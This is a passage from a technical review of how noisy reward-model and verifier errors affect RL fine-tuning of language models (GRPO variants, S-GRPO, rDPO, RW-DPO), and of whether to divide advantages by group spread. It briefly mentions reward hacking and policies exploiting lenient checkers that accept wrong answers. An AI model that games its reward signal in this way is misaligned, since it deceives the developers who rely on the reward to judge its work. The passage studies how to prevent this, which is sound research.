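|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow Llama3.1-8B (mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.3% |

Error rates measured on answers with an altered number may not hold for the policy's own mistakes, which can be more or less convincing. The threshold is also a problem for reward models trained only on comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary and moving it changes both error rates.

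With the RLHFlow model's error rates, a group of five with four accepted answers has $v = -0.15$, so the size of its update depends entirely on the floor.

### Gains from a change of scale

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small policies on GSM8K for ten epochs, using either artificially flipped marks or marks from a reward model. The table lists some of the final accuracies for Dr. GRPO. With accurate marks, the Qwen policy reached 74.3% and the Llama policy 65.7%.

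| Policy | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Flips, $p_+ = 0.1$, $p_- = 0.2$ | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Flips, $p_+ = 0.4$, $p_- = 0.5$ | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Flips, $p_+ = 0.1$, $p_- = 0.2$ | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Flips, $p_+ = 0.4$, $p_- = 0.5$ | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |

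The correction helped in all 22 main comparisons with Dr. GRPO, including six with larger models on MATH. Because the correction only changes the scale of the advantages, the gains must come from larger update steps, a relatively weaker KL penalty or chance. El Mansouri and colleagues did not compare it with an uncorrected run using a higher learning rate or a smaller KL coefficient.

The Llama policy did better with corrected marks than with accurate ones, 71.0% against 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Corrected marks cannot contain more information than accurate ones, so the gain may also have come from larger updates, which would then have improved the run with accurate marks too.

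The main runs also left out PPO's clipping. In a 50-step test with the Llama policy at the lower flip rates, standard clipping raised accuracy without the correction from 51.3% to 57.0%. Accuracy was 58.0% with the correction alone and 61.0% with both.

The results for GRPO give an idea of how much chance matters. Here the policy is Qwen3-0.6B.

| Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected marks, ordinary spread | Corrected marks and spread |
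|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, $p_+ = 0.2$, $p_- = 0.1$ | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| RLHFlow Llama3.1-8B | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The first two columns of results should be the same because the advantages are the same, but the results differ by up to 3.7 points, more than the full correction gains in any row. The drop to 72.8 can only be variation between runs, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' own proof, although they interpret it as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary.

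### One success among eight answers

S-GRPO (stable GRPO) also starts from an assumed flip rate but uses it to decide which groups to trust. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on right answers reached through faulty reasoning. They treat these as false positives, and sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer as a false negative.

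Groups with a single success or a single failure are the easiest to distort. If the checker accepts one of eight answers and that answer is wrong, all the advantages should be zero, but under GRPO their absolute values add up to 5.3. If it accepts four of the eight and one of those is wrong, the absolute errors add up to only 3.5. False lone successes are also common. With a flip rate of 10%, a group of eight wrong answers has exactly one apparent success 38% of the time.

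S-GRPO assumes that every mark flips independently with the same probability $p$ in both directions. If $\bar r$ is the share of accepted answers in a group, the estimated share of truly correct ones is

$$t = \frac{\bar r - p}{1-2p},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The method multiplies all the group's advantages by a weight $w$, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the true advantages $A_i^*$. Both sets of advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so

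$$\mathbb{E}\big[(wA_i - A_i^*)^2\big] = w^2 - 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_i, A_i^*) + 1.$$

This is smallest when $w$ equals the covariance, which works out as

$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}.$$

For a group with one success in eight, $\bar r$ is 0.125. With $p = 0.10$, $t$ is 0.031 and the weight is 0.42, compared with 0.8 for a group with four successes. With $p = 0.12$ the weight falls to 0.19, and with $p = 0.15$ it is zero, because the flip rate alone could explain the success. A small change in the assumed rate therefore determines whether the policy learns from rare successes on hard problems. Like UARM's reliability weights, this weight can't correct the sign of an advantage.

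### Two opposite weights

Noise-corrected GRPO treats the same groups in the opposite way. El Mansouri and colleagues show that flips multiply GRPO's average gradient on a prompt by $\gamma$ times the ratio of the true spread to the observed one. Noise-corrected GRPO divides by an estimate of this factor. For symmetric flips, the factor is the same expression as the weight that S-GRPO multiplies by. With a flip rate of 10% in both directions, an accepted answer in a group of eight gets the following advantages.

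| Rule | One success in eight | Four successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | +4.68 | +1.13 |
| S-GRPO | +1.11 | +0.80 |

Noise-corrected GRPO is designed to make the average update equal to the one that accurate marks would give, but it makes each update noisier. S-GRPO keeps each update close to the accurate one, but its updates are too small on average. The first approach makes more sense when training averages over very many groups, and the second when a few misleading groups can do lasting damage. Neither paper compares its rule with the other's.

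Shen and colleagues report that with 20% of the marks flipped at random, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned more slowly. Random flips are exactly the kind of noise S-GRPO assumes. GRPO doesn't always fail at such error rates, however. El Mansouri and colleagues found that a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10% lowered its final accuracy by only 2.7 points.

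*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, finds similar variation. When one PPO experiment reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no marks were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Without artificial flips, S-GRPO averaged 56.0 over four mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 51.5 for GRPO, and 49.7 compared with 46.3 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. These figures average each run's three best checkpoints. Shen and colleagues chose $p$ by comparing the final accuracy that several values produced, and used 0.10 for the larger model and 0.15 for the smaller. In practice, $p$ is therefore tuned rather than measured as an error rate. At 0.15, training ignores every group with only one success or one failure.

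### Swapped pairs in DPO

When a reward model labels pairs for DPO, its errors matter only if they reverse which response is labelled as preferred. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with reversed labels, and let $\Delta$ be the implicit score of the response labelled as preferred minus that of the other response. The DPO loss for the pair is $L(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$. With the label reversed, it would be $L(-\Delta)$.

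Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss called rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-p)\,L(\Delta) - p\,L(-\Delta)}{1-2p}.$$

If random swaps of the labels occur at rate $p$, this loss averages to the DPO loss for the correct label. The coefficient of the correct label's loss averages $\big((1-p)^2 - p^2\big)/(1-2p) = 1$, and the terms for the reversed label cancel.

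The identity $L(-\Delta) = L(\Delta) + \Delta$ makes the effect of the correction easier to see. It turns the corrected loss into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = L(\Delta) - \frac{p}{1-2p}\,\Delta .$$

The correction adds a constant push to DPO that widens the gap in the direction of the label. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), averages the losses for the two possible labels, $(1-p)L(\Delta) + pL(-\Delta) = L(\Delta) + p\Delta$, which adds a constant push against the label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the label when $p = 0.2$.

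| Loss | Policy contradicts label ($\Delta = -3$) | Undecided ($\Delta = 0$) | Policy agrees ($\Delta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

DPO gives a pair that contradicts the policy 20 times the gradient weight of one that agrees with it. In rDPO the ratio is only 3.4, which reduces the relative influence of swapped pairs once the policy ranks most pairs correctly. But rDPO gives every pair more weight than DPO does, including the swapped ones, and that weight never falls to zero. The resulting updates cancel only on average over many labels. Most datasets label each pair once, so the updates have to cancel across similar pairs.

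Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of policy, the estimation error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs swapped, and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Achieving the same guarantee as with no swapped pairs therefore takes 2.8 times as many comparisons when 20% of the pairs are swapped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The method requires a value for $p$, which they suggest choosing by cross-validation.

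### What random swaps do to ordinary DPO

Random swaps shrink the gaps that ordinary DPO learns, but they do not reverse them as long as the swap rate $p$ is below one half. If annotators would choose the better response 98% of the time and 20% of the labels are swapped, the better response wins in only 79% of the labels. The target gap for DPO is then 1.3 instead of 4.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for DPO and two similar losses after a limited number of training steps. They measure the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the prompts form two tight, well-separated clusters with opposite preferences, this share stays close to zero until the swap rate $p$ nears 50%, because the correct labels in each cluster outnumber the swapped ones. With less distinct clusters, the number of comparisons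 needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2p)^2$, the same factor as in rDPO's guarantee.

Im and Li tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's inclinations. It took more swaps to reduce accuracy for a "willingness to make acausal trades" than for a "desire to remove safety precautions", whose positive and negative examples were closer together in the model's internal representations. The theory covers choices between two fixed answers, so it shows that a policy can still rank pairs correctly, but not that it writes equally good responses.

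### Weights for individual pairs

A single swap rate applies the same correction to every pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, instead train a small network to weight each pair based on the two responses' implicit scores. Earlier methods of this kind adjusted the weights to improve results on a set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues avoid the need for clean labels by translating prompts from English to Chinese and back, then adjusting the weights so that the policy's confident preferences between two responses stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

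Labels were swapped at random in two datasets, Llama-2-7B was trained on them, and GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of plain DPO. The table shows each method's lead over DPO (wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons) and the average weights that the network gave to the two kinds of pairs.

| Task and swap rate | rDPO's lead | Learned weights' lead | Weight, unswapped pairs | Weight, swapped pairs |
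|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 33 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 40% | 41 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 25 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 22 | 24 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With 40% of the dialogue labels swapped, the network hardly distinguishes swapped labels from unswapped ones, and the advantage over rDPO almost disappears. Im and Li cite estimates that at least a quarter of the labels in this dataset are already wrong. If so, the swaps bring the share of wrong labels to about 45%, which leaves little to learn from.

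The learned network may also be more complex than necessary. A fixed weighting function, $\sigma(\Delta)$, which shrinks when the policy contradicts the label, came within about 3 points of the network's win rate in three of six settings.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each preference pair a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label matches the true preference. At 1 the pair counts as in DPO, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as if its label were reversed. Their method, RW-DPO, first trains an ordinary DPO policy, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

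Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect swapped labels. Suppose we knew a pair's true score gap $d$ and considered a swapped label as likely as a correct one. The best possible guess from one label about whether it was swapped would still be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 1.8% for a gap of 4. When the gap is close to zero, a single label gives almost no evidence of whether it was swapped.

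The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, and a reward model judged the responses. The table shows win rates against DPO trained without added swaps. Both rDPO and cDPO were given the true swap rate.

| Method | No swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
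| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

These conditions suit rDPO perfectly, because the swaps were random and rDPO was given their exact rate. It still recovered only about half of what DPO lost on average.

RW-DPO did much better, but probably not mainly by finding the swapped pairs. It down-weighted 30–31% of the swapped pairs and 11–13% of the others, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been swapped. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, did equally well although it corrected swapped and unswapped pairs to the same extent. Both methods also beat DPO when there were no added swaps, so they may work partly by keeping the policy from fitting every label too closely.

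### When the error rate varies

The error rate of learned scores is rarely constant, because the same amount of noise reverses far more decisions when a score is near the acceptance threshold or when two compared scores are close.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, analyse this case for pairs. If a pair has its own swap probability $\eta$, the swaps add $\eta\Delta$ to its average DPO loss, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in favour of the truly better response. Using rDPO with a single rate $p$ leaves

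$$L(\Delta) + \frac{\eta - p}{1-2p}\,\Delta.$$

The extra term disappears only if $\eta = p$. Suppose half the pairs are clear and never swapped, while the other half are close and swapped 40% of the time. Correcting for the average rate of 20% then pushes the policy to keep widening the gaps on the clear pairs, but stops it from widening the gaps on the close pairs beyond 0.7. Zhu and colleagues instead reweight individual tokens based on the probability the policy assigns to them. They report that this beats methods that weight whole responses or pairs.

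Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels on close pairs will favour the lower-scoring response, so not every such label needs correcting. If annotators prefer one response 60% of the time, the 40% of labels that favour the other accurately reflect how close the pair is. A correction that treats them as errors exaggerates the difference between the two responses.

For right-or-wrong marks, error rates that vary between prompts are less of a problem than error rates that vary between responses. If the rates depend only on the prompt, the correction still only shifts and stretches each group's marks, so the update directions stay right on average. But if a reward model accepts 40% of long wrong answers and only 10% of short ones, training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Correcting with one average rate cannot remove this bias. Separate rates for long and short answers would bring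 the average mark for wrong answers of either length back to zero, but using them requires knowing in advance that length matters.

Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that real checkers violate both assumptions. In one study, a checker rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another, mistakes on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of this. Correlated errors can do less damage than independent ones. Flipping marks for whole groups, at rates of up to 15%, lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

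Error rates also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If it also rejected more than 17% of correct answers, $\gamma$ would become negative and training would favour wrong answers. A correction based on the earlier rates would make those updates larger without fixing their direction.

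A checker's marks alone do not reveal a change in its error rate. If it accepts 20% of answers, the accepted answers may all be correct, or every answer it checked may be wrong and its false-positive rate may be 20%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The paper's correction relies on audits, which are additional checks of whether answers are correct. In its experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

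## Does dividing by the spread help or harm?

Most of the methods above start either from GRPO's advantage, which divides each deviation by the group's spread, or from the undivided deviation. Researchers disagree about which is better. Dividing all the deviations in a group by the same positive number leaves their signs and proportions unchanged, so the choice only affects how much each prompt counts relative to the others in the batch.

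### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division. In their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), the advantage is simply

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective* points out that the policy gradient for the expected score does not divide by the spread. Dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because the scores vary least there. The paper calls this a "question-level difficulty bias".

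Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of each response. That division gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones, which favours long wrong answers. In a test with exact right-or-wrong marks on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing accuracy. The test removed both divisions at once, and the shorter answers probably come from the change in length weighting, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread.

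The table gives Dr. GRPO's advantages for the three example groups. The last two columns show each group's share of the total push, ignoring signs, if the three groups form one batch.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share, Dr. GRPO | Share, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (correct scores) | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 27% | 35% |
| Group B (near-tie) | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.3% | 35% |
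| Group C (third response wrongly scored 10) | 0 | −1 | +8 | −3 | −4 | 73% | 31% |

Dr. GRPO is safer than GRPO in near-ties but more exposed to a single large error. It gives the near-tie almost no influence, whereas GRPO gives it as much as the group with real differences. However, Dr. GRPO lets group C, which contains the large error, dominate the batch. If the wrong score were 100 instead of 10, group C's share would rise to 96% under Dr. GRPO and stay at about a third under GRPO.

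### Signal and error in a near-tie

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, extend the case against dividing to learned scores. They write each score as a true value plus an error,

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad s^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2,$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the error. GRPO scales every group to the same spread, so when the true values are close together, most of what it scales up is error.

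Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table splits the typical (root-mean-square) advantage into the part due to true differences and the part due to error.

| Spread of true values | GRPO, true part | GRPO, error part | Dr. GRPO, true part | Dr. GRPO, error part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
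| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

In each row, the ratio of true differences to error is the same for both rules. But under GRPO, a group without any true differences adds ten times as much error to the update as a group with clear ones, whereas under Dr. GRPO every group adds the same amount. *Pref-GRPO* calls this effect "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) similarly proves that any small disturbance of fixed size changes the normalised advantages more when the group's spread is smaller.

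The argument depends on errors being about equally large in every group. If a reward model makes its worst errors in the groups where its scores vary most, as in group C, dividing by the spread reduces the damage those errors do to the rest of the batch.

### A test with a learned reward model

Li and colleagues tested dividing by the spread while developing DARLING, a method that rewards responses for being both good and different from one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with a group of eight responses to each prompt and quality scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. Some runs multiplied the quality score by a measure of diversity, based either on word sequences that no other response in the group contained or on differences in meaning. Each cell below gives the result with division, then without it.

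| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unique word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. Each row compares only two training runs, and the Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. But the results largely agree across rewards and benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

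It is less clear that reduced noise caused the improvement, because removing the division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for self-driving vehicles, analyses this effect for rewards between 0 and 1. Their spread is at most 0.5, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, at least doubles every advantage. Removing the division makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, and *Plan-R1* restores the balance with a fixed constant.

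With learned scores, removing the division can make the KL penalty stronger or weaker relative to the reward. The scores used to test RoVR-GSPO had a typical within-group spread of 0.165, so removing the division there would make the penalty about six times as strong. In group A, with a spread of 1.41, it would make the penalty weaker. A stronger penalty could by itself preserve diversity and limit reward hacking. The DARLING experiments included a KL penalty, but Li and colleagues report no run that removed the division and adjusted the penalty to compensate.

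They also found that dividing by the spread made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong marks, and they attribute this to the absence of noise. It may also be because right-or-wrong marks keep the spread within narrow limits, so dividing by it changes little whether or not the marks are accurate.

### One vote out of forty

An experiment with noisy marks of 0 or 1 can help separate these explanations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music in response to requests on Reddit. Several people reply to each request, usually naming different titles. The standard method picks one of the people who replied at random and gives a recommended title a 1 if that person named it. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

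Despite this noise, dividing by each group's spread gave similar results to dividing by one scale for the whole batch. It did better in six of ten settings and worse in four, and all but one of the differences were under 0.6 points. This suggests that division has little effect on right-or-wrong marks mainly because their spread varies so little.

Fractional rewards remove that limit. Suppose a title's reward is the share of people who named it. One of eight recommendation lists contains a title that one person in 40 named, and the other lists score zero. The first list's reward is only 0.02 above the group's mean, but GRPO turns that difference into an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. Division can amplify one person's vote by a factor equal to the number of people who replied.

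One run with such averaged rewards did diverge, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, which also controlled the length of the lists, remained stable, and the researchers conclude that their result "describes a worst case, not a typical outcome". At this setting, dividing by each group's spread recovered 22.5% of people's titles, slightly more than the 22.0% recovered with a single batch scale. Amplifying a small difference sometimes amplifies useful information, because a lone vote isn't necessarily an error. In the film data, 88% of the titles were each named by only one person, and many of those were presumably good suggestions.

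### Why low-spread groups fade without division

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study agents that learn games, web shopping and other tasks over several steps. They give a general bound on how much a group can change the policy. As before, let $X_i$ be the gradient vector of response $i$. Without division, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\,X_i \right\rVert \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert X_i\rVert^2},$$

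so the update shrinks with the spread $s$. With division, the factor $s$ disappears, and a near-tie can move the policy as far as any other group.

Letting the reward gradient fade as the spread shrinks has a drawback, because the KL penalty and any bonus for varied output do not shrink with it. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, the gradient from rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from these other terms stayed flat. The other terms therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, and the researchers argue that the policy then drifts towards stock reasoning that sounds varied but ignores the prompt.

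The proposed remedy, dropping the prompts with the lowest variance, raised GRPO's peak success rate on the puzzle game Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% and helped on two of the three other tasks. Dr. GRPO's results changed by at most 1.4 points, which makes sense if it already gives those prompts little weight.

A group with a wide spread can still be uninformative. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips on ice, filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random but lost its advantage when 80% or more were. At that level of randomness, luck causes much of the variation in rewards.

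FrozenLake also produced the largest difference between the two rules. Without filtering, GRPO reached 70.9% success and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%, although they differed by less than a point on the other three tasks. The game gives a reward only for reaching the goal. If early successes were rare, Dr. GRPO may have learned too little from them, but a result from one task could also reflect an unlucky run.

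### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the spread as a way to choose the step size. The gradient gives the direction of steepest improvement, and the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, limits how far a step can safely go. A common step size is one divided by the curvature.

In the simplest case, a prompt's success probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ depends on a single parameter. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the right-or-wrong marks. Its curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which never exceeds that variance in size. When the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, the variance is small, so the curvature is small too and a longer step is safe.

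Ge and colleagues prove a similar bound for a simplified policy with many parameters. Over a whole neighbourhood, their curvature bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, which is GRPO's divisor. At a single point, the curvature is at most proportional to the variance, but this doesn't justify dividing by the variance because a step moves away from that point.

Their convergence guarantee with division is better than the one without it by the factor

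$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{average spread},$$

provided that $C$ is below 1, which means an average spread below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, $C$ ended at 0.47. The proof assumes exact gradients, error-free marks, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. The last assumption became less accurate as training went on.

The argument does not apply to near-ties in learned scores, because a flat curve makes long steps safe only if they go in the right direction. In group B, the estimated direction is entirely error, so a longer step moves the policy further in a random direction. Ge and colleagues limit their claims to checkable answers and leave learned rewards to future work.

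Their experiments compared dividing by each group's spread, dividing by one scale for the whole batch, and not dividing at all. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, dividing by each group's spread gave the best results. After 300 steps, training accuracy was higher than without division by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three methods performed about equally.

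Bay and Yearick help explain the lead on hard problems. For right-or-wrong marks, they show that a group's update equals the difference between the average gradient vectors of its correct and incorrect answers, multiplied by $s$ in GRPO and $s^2$ in Dr. GRPO. Problems that the policy rarely solves have a small $s$, so Dr. GRPO shrinks their updates much more than GRPO does. In a toy simulation with one parameter per problem, the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of that gap may come from GRPO's larger steps overall.

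Rare successes can also be lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that in a group of 16, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without dividing by the spread, they would be 0.94 and 0.50. Dividing therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of the lone success, even if the policy guessed the answer.

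Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, a variant that samples prompts in proportion to their spread and then divides by it. The two factors cancel on average, so each prompt has the same overall influence as in Dr. GRPO. In the 7-billion-parameter run on mostly solved problems, IS-GRPO performed slightly better than the other methods. Dividing may therefore help more by keeping individual steps at a suitable size than by giving low-spread prompts extra weight.

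### When a small difference is real

The strongest experimental evidence for division comes from training models to call software tools. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added two rule-based rewards, one from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool correctly and one of 0 or 1 for following the required output format. The table shows averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

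| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without dividing by the spread, the policy learned to choose tools about as well as with it, but never learned the format. This may be because format affects the reward much less than correctness does. If one response in a group of four differs from the others only in having the right format, its raw advantage is 0.75. If it instead gets 3 for correctness while the others get −3, its advantage is 4.5. GRPO divides by the spread, which makes the advantage 1.73 in both cases, so groups that differ only in format influence the policy as much as groups that differ in correctness.

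This is like a near-tie, except that the small difference is real. Dividing by the spread helps here for the same reason it harms training in group B. GDPO and GROW address the problem more directly by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

Division can also shrink important differences. In *Plan-R1*, groups that contain unsafe driving routes have a wider spread of rewards than groups with only safe routes. Dividing by this spread makes GRPO give less weight to the prompts that matter most for safety, so *Plan-R1* replaces the spread with a constant.

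### One scale for the whole batch

A middle course subtracts each group's own mean but divides by a scale shared by the whole batch. With $B$ groups of $K$ responses, one version is

$$A_{g,i} = \frac{r_{g,i} - \bar r_g}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{BK}\sum_{g=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_{g,i} - \bar r_g)^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalises over a whole batch, so GRPO's division by each group's spread is unusual. Dividing by the batch's spread instead also makes the advantages independent of the reward model's overall scale, but it preserves their relative sizes across groups, as Dr. GRPO does.

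Lin and colleagues show why these ratios matter in *ViRA*, where a response may receive a small penalty for zooming in on an image one more time than necessary. If all 12 responses in a group are correct and one is penalised, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong gets only −1. Using a shared scale keeps the penalty's effect proportionate to its size.

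Tian and colleagues share the scale in STAR-GRPO because a spread estimated from 4 to 16 scores is unstable, particularly after unreliable scores have been given less weight. *ReCal* (2026), a method for training a model to choose which language model should answer a query, multiplies each group's advantages by the ratio of the group's spread to the batch average, keeping the ratio within fixed limits. With assumed limits of 0.1 and 1.5, applying this to GRPO's advantages in a batch of the three example groups gives the following pushes.

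| Rule | Best response in group A | Top-scoring response in group B | Wrongly scored response in group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Dr. GRPO | 2.00 | 0.02 | 8.00 |
| One scale for the batch | 0.77 | 0.008 | 3.10 |
| Ratio to average spread, with limits | 1.06 | 0.14 | 2.83 |

The shared scale avoids amplifying near-ties, but the outlier still gets four times the push of the best response in group A. The error also raises the scale for every group, although one such error would barely change it in a batch of 128 groups. The version with limits reduces the outlier's relative influence but slightly increases the push on the near-tie.

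A shared scale doesn't protect against near-ties when they make up the whole batch. Five groups like group B would get the same advantages as under GRPO. This could happen late in training, when the policy writes similar responses to each prompt. Dr. GRPO's updates would then shrink, while updates with a shared scale would stay at full size.

### Learned scores and exact rewards

Only the DARLING experiments used scores from a learned reward model to compare training with and without division, and they favour training without it. The experiments that favour division, on GSM8K, FrozenLake and tool calls, all used rewards from fixed rules. This fits the signal-and-error argument, because a small difference between rule-based rewards is usually real, while a small difference between learned scores may be error.

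The evidence about learned scores is limited to one policy and one reward model, with no control for the changed strength of the KL penalty. No experiment compares all three choices of scale on learned scores, or adds errors of known size to find the spread at which division starts to do harm.

For learned scores, the most defensible default is therefore to use a fixed or shared scale, which keeps the KL penalty in balance, instead of dividing by each group's spread. This removes GRPO's limit on how far one response can push the policy, so it needs separate protection against large errors. UARM's reliability weights would offer finer control, but they still need to be tested in policy training.

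## Is an extreme score a signal or an error?

W-MPO gives the most weight to the scores farthest from the group's mean, on the grounds that noise seldom moves such a response to the wrong side of the mean. Robust methods limit the influence of those scores because they may come from large errors. The safer choice depends on how often the reward model makes large errors and how often the policy writes responses that really are much better or worse than the rest of the group.

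### A calculation with ordinary and gross errors

Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\tau$. For a response that scores $s$ above the mean,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\tau^2}, \qquad P(\text{quality} > 0 \mid s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

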